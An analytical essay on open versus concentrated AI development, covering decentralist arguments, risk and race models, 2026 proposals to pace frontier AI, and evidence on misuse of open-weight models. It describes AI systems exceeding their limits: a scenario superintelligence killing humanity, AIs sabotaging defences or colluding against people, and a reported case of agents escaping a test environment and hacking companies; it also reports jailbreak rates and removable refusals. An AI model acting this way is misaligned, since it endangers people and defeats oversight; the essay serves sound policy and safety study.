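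Cryptography is a better example for decentralists. Once somebody publishes a good encryption method, anyone can use it, which is partly why governments failed to contain encryption in the 1990s. Cryptocurrency is a harsh test of cryptography, since a thief who obtains the secret keys can take the money anonymously. Thieves have taken a lot, but Buterin points out that most of the money has stayed safe for over a decade.

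In all these cases people could learn from failures and try again. Effective Covid-19 vaccines arrived remarkably fast, within a year, but by then the virus had reached nearly every country. An engineered disease could kill more people and be harder to notice as it spreads. An attacker needs to release it only once, while defenders have to equip millions of buildings beforehand. In July 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio told policymakers to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, according to *Five Things* (2026).

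Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise). He thinks people could find defences against both, but doesn't describe any in detail. If a single attack could be catastrophic, the decentralist premise holds only if the defence is already in place.

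### The dispute over AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, challenged this premise. In its worse ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones.

Buterin replied that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay the same. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with filters and sensors. These defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

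He set three conditions for this. Consensus-1 must not control all the local bodies responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. These conditions are demanding, since an AI that took over the economy without resistance might already have broken all three.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin that it is risky to treat open source as simply bad. He too would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, but he argued that this isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because putting everyone in body armour isn't feasible. He also expected companies to merge, and thought a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Tom Davidson, who has written on AI-enabled coups,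 thought six months would matter little, because an AI takeover would take years, as would building defences.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, before cases of AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. His example is small, but it fits a common pattern in which people pay for defences only after seeing the harm.

Abram Demski's objection is more damaging because it undermines the assumption that errors are independent. In the scenario, the best AI systems are all on the same side, so people would be asking the attackers to design the defences. The AIs could leave out the defences that mattered or design them badly. Demski argued that even thousands of companies might not solve this if they all trained their models on similar data with similar methods. Davidson suggested that human experts could list promising defences themselves and check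 which ones the AI had left out. Kokotajlo replied that people would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary difference in priorities.

### Several powers instead of one

Writers at the Foresight Institute defend a multipolar world, in which several independent actors hold comparable AI power. The opposite extreme is a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level, which might keep the peace with a single superintelligence and strict surveillance. The writers argue that people have examined the dangers of a multipolar world much more closely than those of a singleton, and that builders could prepare for the multipolar dangers in advance. They don't claim to have proved that a multipolar world is safer.

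One of the decentralists' examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. It gives each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who takes over one component gains little else. Its developers proved mathematically that it enforces this separation, and autonomous systems that used it withstood a test by DARPA, the US defence research agency. But seL4 is itself a central authority over every component. Rival AI powers would have no equivalent authority over them unless somebody built one.

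Another Foresight proposal is for personal AI agents to help people reach agreements without a central broker. If the agents were open source, each could inspect another's code and predict whether that agent would keep a promise. That might work for simple programs, but reading the weights of a large neural network reveals much less about what it will do.

Another argument for having several powers is that at least one might have a trustworthy AI, and that humans could decide the outcome by siding with it. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, Lukas Finnveden replied that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

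Buterin himself doubts that a balance among superintelligent AIs would last. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the outcome depends on how AI improves. If two developers' systems both double in capability every year, a two-to-one lead stays two to one. If more capable systems also improve faster, the lead grows. Suppose the leader starts with twice its rival's capability, and their initial annual rates of improvement are 50% and 25%. If each rate rises in proportion to capability, the lead will be three to one after a year and five to one after eighteen months. A single breakthrough could give one developer a decisive lead sooner.

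He draws a fairly moderate conclusion about open models. He thinks spreading capabilities matters because defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, but he doesn't think pushing the frontier forward is good just because it's done in the open. He also prefers tools that extend human thinking, eventually through brain-computer interfaces, to AI that acts on its own.

### Liability and a brake on hardware

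Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that defensive technology would come too late if superintelligence was only a few years away. In his 2025 essay, he proposed two measures to gain time.

The first is legal liability. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does, and this would encourage developers to build tools that follow their users' intentions. Since some users are anonymous or couldn't pay for the damage, he would also hold developers liable, along with deployers, who offer AI as a service. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks on the way to causing a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

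Liability would encourage people to adopt defences without a regulator choosing them, which suits decentralists. But courts act after the harm, and nobody could pay for the damage from a global epidemic. Buterin also sees liability as a kind of tax on control, under which those who keep control of what they build owe more to the public. This could encourage a developer to publish a dangerous model to escape responsibility for it. Buterin thought the strongest models would probably stay closed anyway, but the best open-weight models are now only months behind them.

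If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would contain a lock that stopped them from working unless they received three signatures every week. Each signature would come from a different major international body, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt an ally or shut down only a rival.

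This fits uneasily with decentralism. All three bodies would have to sign to keep the chips running, so any one of them, or an attacker who disabled one, could stop industrial AI everywhere. Governments would also need to make chip manufacturers install the lock and let inspectors check it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin had warned that many people would try to seize any global system for pausing AI and use it for their own ends.

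Under this design, the signatories could halt AI but not direct it, and they would gain no AI of their own. That could make it acceptable to someone who objects mainly to arbitrary power, but not to someone who objects to any central point of control. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects a laptop to manage within about five years what needs a supercomputer today. The defences would have to be ready by then.

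### Decentralisation within limits

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers offers a way to combine local control with a few central rules. He argues that freedom has only ever required that power be "answerable to more than one authority at a time", not that it be small. He draws on political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. The arrangements that lasted had several overlapping ways to catch rule-breakers, and the people who used the resource did much of the monitoring themselves.

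They could also have more than one level. Around Valencia in Spain, associations of farmers divide the water within each irrigation canal. A tribunal that has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. The farmers know their own canal best, but they need someone to apply common rules when farmers on different canals come into conflict.

Chalmers would govern most uses of AI in the same way. Cancer specialists would set the norms for AI in cancer care, and insurers would charge more to clinicians who ignored them. States would handle, together if necessary, the few problems that no profession can, such as securing frontier models' weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He accepts that local institutions can't end the concentration of frontier development in a few laboratories and can only make those laboratories satisfy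 many demands at once.

A reader of the essay objected that professions have their own interests, since taxi drivers, for instance, might call self-driving cars unsafe to keep their jobs. The comparison with water has another weakness. Farmers can see when a neighbour takes too much, and a tribunal can deal with the offender afterwards, but someone running a downloaded model at home is much harder to watch, and a penalty is no use after an irreversible attack. For the most dangerous capabilities, the higher authority would have to act before a developer published the weights, so even this limited form of decentralisation needs a body with the power to refuse a release.

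## The objection that more actors mean more danger

A body that can refuse releases makes sense only if wider access is more dangerous. The usual argument that it is more dangerous is that a catastrophe takes just one careless or malicious actor, so every extra actor with a dangerous capability adds to the risk. Several simple models make this argument precise and show where it fails.

### One failure is enough

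Suppose that *n* actors can each use a powerful AI system, and that each has the same small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. If they act independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% for 10 actors, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000, even if the typical actor is harmless. Altman hoped in 2015 that a decent majority would restrain the few, but *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that nobody stops, so restraint can reduce the risk only by making *p* smaller.

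Decentralists can reply that risk accumulates over time just as it does across actors. If *p* is an annual risk, ten actors also reach 63% after a century. Keeping AI in few hands therefore only postpones the disaster unless *p* falls, and the work that would lower it, such as building the defences that d/acc calls for, might go faster with more people involved. Also, a government with a huge data centre can do far more damage than a hobbyist with one graphics card, so the thousandth actor probably adds less risk than the first.

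A bigger problem is that the formula includes only one kind of disaster, so a single actor comes out as the safest arrangement no matter what that actor then does to everyone else.

### Adding the risk that somebody takes power

The online textbook AI Safety Book describes two opposite dangers. Wide access lets members of the public misuse AI, while narrow control lets officials and elites misuse it, perhaps by locking in their own values. A rough illustration combines them. Let *q* be the chance that a sole controller of advanced AI would seize lasting power, and suppose that this falls to *q*/*n* when *n* equally strong actors can check one another. As long as *pn* is small, it is close to the first formula, so the total risk is roughly

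*pn* + *q*/*n*,

which is lowest when *n* = √(*q*/*p*). With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.001, the best number is about 14 actors. The exact number isn't critical, since anything from 7 to 28 keeps the total below 4%. If *p* is only 0.00001, the best number rises to about 141.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The illustration also assumes that the actors are equally strong, that they fail independently, and that a takeover is exactly as bad as any other catastrophe. Changing the assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

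| Assumption | Best number of actors | Lowest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.2, as above | 14 | 2.8% |
| Each actor is less dangerous: *p* = 0.00001 | 141 | 0.3% |
| Defenders multiply too, so each actor's chance falls as *p*/√*n* | 54 | 1.1% |
| Defenders multiply faster, so each actor's chance falls as *p*/*n* | No limit | Approaches 0.1% |
| Rivals share a weakness, so a tenth of the takeover risk remains however many there are | 13 | 4.7% |

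The third and fourth rows cover most of the decentralist case. If each new user is also a new defender, misuse grows slowly or not at all, and adding actors keeps reducing the risk of a takeover. In the last row, the rivals who are supposed to check one another all run similar software. The best number of actors hardly changes, but the lowest achievable risk is much higher.

Correlation between failures can also help the case for decentralisation. If all the actors ran copies of one model that failed either everywhere or nowhere, extra copies would not make an accident more likely, but any accident would happen everywhere at once.

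Open release involves far more actors. If *q* stays at 0.2 and everyone has the same *p*, five companies leave a 4% risk of a takeover, and a million equal holders of the weights would remove nearly all of it. Release is then safer only if each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe is below about one in 25 million. Even this threshold is too lenient, because most people who download a model don't have the computers to resist anybody. If a million downloads added just one actor strong enough to resist a takeover, the threshold would be about one in 150 million.

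A model of modest ability may be able to meet this threshold, strict as it sounds, because hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophe and most of those who do would fail. The threshold becomes hard to meet when a model can supply the skill that such people lack.

### When everybody means well

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even people who all want the best for everyone will do too many harmful things if any one of them can act alone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic person's estimate is positive, though the average estimate may be quite accurate.

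Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The figures for groups come from the first formula, with *p* now the chance of an honest misjudgement.

In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but one person was enough to start an invasion that ruined large areas of farmland. The three philosophers also describe how staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb worked and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Probably only four governments had known this before, and each had chosen to keep it secret.

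Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. If five companies have similar models, one can release its model even if the other four think release would be too dangerous. If all five voted and respected the result, the chance of a mistaken release in the numerical example would fall from 58% to about 3%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse depends on people acting on their first impressions. A more careful person would reason that their decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others have probably all judged publication harmful. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, nobody can tell from the silence what the others think. In the stable outcome, people who favour publication go ahead only some of the time. For example, if there are 15 people who are each right 75% of the time and consider a harmful release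 as bad as a missed good one, each person in favour should publish with a probability of about 15%.

This helps less than the post's title suggests. Under those assumptions, harmful publications still happen about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their first impression. The group also misses about 18% of good publications. A majority vote would get either kind of decision wrong less than 2% of the time, so the post recommends collaboration too.

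Decentralists have a better reply from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might well be worse off if people had always deferred to their peers, because mavericks and dissidents started much of what later generations regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the hopelessness of the US position in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past scholars were perhaps so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Their answer is somewhat speculative, but humanity has survived all its past mistakes, so history is limited evidence about mistakes that would destroy it.

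The curse also works in reverse. If any one member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too few good things. A licensing system in which several agencies must all approve a model would have this bias.

None of this rules out spreading a technology widely once a group has decided to release it. But a vote among the few companies able to release a model wouldn't satisfy advocates of democratic control. Bostrom and colleagues note there may be moral reasons to include everyone the decision affects, which for a frontier model could mean most of the world.

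### What openness does to a race

In these models, developers simply hold a capability, but in practice they also compete to build the next one, and openness affects how they compete. Bostrom first circulated his analysis of this in 2016, soon after OpenAI's launch. He mainly considered the publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas rather than trained weights.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in compute and data, so more of them stay close to the front. A leader may then be unable to pause without losing its lead. Suppose making a new system safe takes six months of work that can begin only once the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead can't. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards, and harder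 for them all to agree to wait. Safety measures that reduce performance are also a greater disadvantage in a close race. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a big lead can use it and stay ahead.

Bostrom distinguishes two political effects of openness. Openness makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI, which was OpenAI's original hope, and it also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton could be a world federation in which billions of people have a say, so someone could fear rule by a small group and still want a singleton.

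He worries about a world with no singleton. If engineering a destructive microbe became cheap while protection stayed very expensive, somebody in a world of many independent powers would sooner or later release one. He also imagines rival owners copying digital workers until the last copy earned only the cost of its hardware and electricity. Those workers might be capable of suffering, and a country that passed laws to protect them would lose business to one that didn't.

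Openness doesn't always favour small developers over established powers. In a deliberately simple model, Bostrom supposes that building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher discovers any given idea at a rate *r* per year. The probability of having all the ideas after *y* years is (1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k* for a lone researcher and (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k* for a group of *n* researchers.

If *r* = 0.01 and three ideas are missing, a group of 100 has about a 25% chance of finding them all within a year, and a lone researcher has about a one in a million chance. If other people have already published two of the three, the chances rise to 63% and 1%. Openness has then cut the group's advantage from a factor of roughly 256,000 to 64. A lone researcher would still be unlikely to win, but thousands of them together might be serious competition.

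This applies only if ideas are the bottleneck. If compute is, publishing ideas gives more influence to whoever can buy the most chips, usually governments and rich companies. The cost of frontier training suggests that compute is now more of a bottleneck than ideas. Publishing research may therefore tighten the race among the companies that can afford frontier training without letting many others join.

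Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that lived alongside them. AI systems built from one template might all have the same flaw, and open development makes a shared template more likely. Even simple trading programs can interact badly, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. If AI systems competed for human customers, people would still need a state strong enough to enforce the law. Without one, he suggests, they might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to side with a powerful neighbour to stay safe.

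Decentralists can accept much of this and ask for more varied designs. But one excellent free model gives everybody a reason to build on it, so open release can easily reduce the variety they need.

He does find some benefits for safety. Developers can deceive themselves about whether a system is safe more easily than about whether it works, so outside critics may help safety research more than they help capabilities. And if competitors trusted that they would share in the benefits whoever won, they would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But a developer can't make a credible promise to share if it stays free to become closed later. OpenAI's founders, for example, soon expected it to become less open.

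Overall, Bostrom tentatively concludes that a tighter race is bad for humanity's long-term survival. His preferred compromise is partial openness, in which developers share their safety methods, goals and plans and let outsiders scrutinise them, but don't necessarily publish everything needed to build the system.

The argument about pausing assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. A decentralist who distrusts the leading company will expect it to use the lead for profit or power instead, in which case a close rival offers some protection.

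### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to the bottom as a simple game. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety.

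A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. When everyone knows everything, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. If the runner-up is Δ behind, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give in two cases:

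| What teams know | Skill matters less, high enmity (μ = 2, *e* = 1): 2 teams | Same: 5 teams | Skill matters more, lower enmity (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5): 2 teams | Same: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. It always does when every team's capability is public, because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

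More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's progress. This is a problem for advocates of openness and for regulators who want companies to publish test results, since a company that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But keeping companies ignorant isn't a realistic policy, because outsiders can test any model on sale.

Decentralists have two good replies to the model. First, it leaves out what the winner does with the AI, so a lone team is perfectly safe in the model because it has nobody to race against. Somebody who fears dictatorship will not accept that. Second, the model shows that risk depends on more than the number of teams. With five teams, public information and μ = 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%, almost as much as removing three of the teams would.

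Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. But sharing code also makes teams' capabilities more alike, which raises the risk in the same way as a lower μ. Sharing could therefore raise or lower the risk overall.

The model describes a single race with one winner. In practice, frontier companies release new AI systems every few months, and a company that causes a small accident can lose customers or face regulation before it builds anything more dangerous. The real race is therefore more forgiving than the modelled one, as long as accidents stay small.

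### Does slowing down need few actors?

Events in 2026 tested the argument about pausing in practice. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The title refers to a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

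In an open letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, frontier lab employees wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for a pause.

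In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

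At the end of November he outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* lists its main elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor
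- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Having few actors clearly helped the September proposal. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it soon after it appeared, as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A plan that needed the consent of thousands of developers could hardly have moved so fast. Embedding evaluators is also practical only if there are few organisations to embed them in.

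But having few actors was not enough to secure a slowdown. President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. This is the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse. Any major power that stays out can spoil a slowdown, so even two governments may be too many. By the time of his second essay, Amodei could point to some progress, namely a US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

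Anthropic also slowed down somewhat on its own, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Competition therefore limited restraint but didn't prevent it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the top US developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

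Those figures suggest how long democracies could slow down before China caught up. If slowing down delayed each new generation of their models by two or three months and Chinese developers didn't slow at all, a lead of six to 12 months would last two to six generations. Open release could shorten that period, because followers can build on published weights. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, but it does want a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

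Critics of pacing object most to who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want several independent regulators, but they don't show that an unregulated race would be safer.

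Decentralists can also argue that pacing and open release concern different groups. A slowdown has to bind the few organisations that can afford a frontier training run, and a million people running last year's model don't make that harder. This argument mostly holds while frontier training stays expensive. It would no longer hold if many people could use downloaded models to automate AI research, or if training became cheap enough for thousands of groups.

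Many actors can sometimes coordinate. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues cite it as a case of scientists giving up the freedom to act alone. There were many of these scientists, but they knew one another, depended on the same journals and funders, and had no trillion-dollar market to lose. Companies that rent large data centres are at least as easy to identify as the microbiologists were, but people who retrain downloaded models at home are harder to identify.

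## What released model weights have shown about risk and scrutiny

A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, ban those who misuse it and repair weak safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and it permanently loses these powers over every downloaded copy. Only the user can see what a model does on a private machine. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, publishing a dangerous model therefore creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

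Safeguards are also weaker when weights are released. The filters that check requests and answers run on the host's servers, so they don't come with the weights. A developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can alter them, and AISI notes that this often makes refusals easy to undo.

Some leading open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic,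 which competes with Z.ai, but a joint British and American government evaluation also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

### What a release adds

A published model that can do harm doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, because people may be able to do the same harm without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging releases by their marginal risk. This is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. Their framework has six steps:

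1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and his co-authors checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found that most had skipped at least one. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, often showed that a model could supply worrying information but did not check whether a search engine could too. The evidence was much clearer for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which downloadable image generators had made cheap and easy to produce.

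One difficulty with marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every release adds 5% to the expected harm, each increase looks negligible, but fifteen of them more than double the harm. A developer can also point to a rival's equally risky release and say that its own adds nothing.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with its closed model o3, which performed better. This was a sensible test because it measured what a determined user could do with the weights. But the result applies only to the training methods OpenAI tried and the tools that existed at the time, while the weights will be available indefinitely.

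### Evidence from hacking

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides much of what the framework requires. All three work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the correction and target people who don't have it yet. Such attacks used to take a lot of time and skill, or special access to the best closed models.

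The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per attempt and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of compute each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, intervened, so companies that host a model don't necessarily monitor how it is used.

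This is good evidence that open weights have made one kind of attack cheaper and easier. The work was still expensive, since the team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, and a similar sum spent on attacking Google's Chrome produced nothing. Mozilla can reduce the danger by keeping fixes private until it is ready to ship them. The experiment also helped Firefox, because the most recent attacks relied on a second, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla repaired. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

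Reports of real attacks are less precise. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agency did not say how much open models and resellers each contributed. If attackers could easily switch to resellers, open models would add less risk than their popularity suggests, though the companies hosting the models can shut down resellers' accounts when they find them.

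The agency also said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. So far, AI seems to have made familiar kinds of attacks faster and more frequent.

### How far behind open models are

Marginal risk is usually measured against the best closed model, so it depends heavily on how far open models trail that model. In December 2026 the engineer Sebastian Raschka estimated the lag using a fixed version of one capability index, so that scores from different years would be comparable. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he took the date a model's weights were released and looked back for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well.

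By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out in November. Most other leading open-weight models had been two to six months behind. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but 93 days had passed since a closed model first matched its score. The lag for the same model can therefore be two months or three, depending on when it is measured, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

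Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index between January and May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on a separate cybersecurity index in October and found that the best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. AISI's own tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released in 2025. On 70 short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, but in a simulated attack on a company network it only matched one nearly seven months older.

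The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train their models on material from public tests, deliberately or not, so comparisons based on those tests could understate the lag.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. More recently, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-secured company network in every completed run. The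 testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the public receives open weights in roughly that condition. If the lag stays at six or seven months, anyone with enough hardware could have a comparable model in the first half of 2027.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If users can remove safeguards, a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered data. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then passed some of the flagged documents to a smaller AI model that selected which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute.

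The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and roughly as well on everything else. They also withstood an attempt to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. These models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter had removed. Results also depend on the filter. In a similar experiment that year, Anthropic's researchers reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction by only about a third.

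Moonshot has since tried filtering on a model roughly 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. It removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor.

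This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge about particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns, so filtering is more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard with the best closed model as the baseline, so it allows Moonshot to publish more dangerous models whenever closed developers advance.

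### The benefits of published weights

Advocates of open release claim at least five benefits, some of which don't require a developer to publish the weights.

| Benefit | Would access granted by the developer be enough? |
|---|---|
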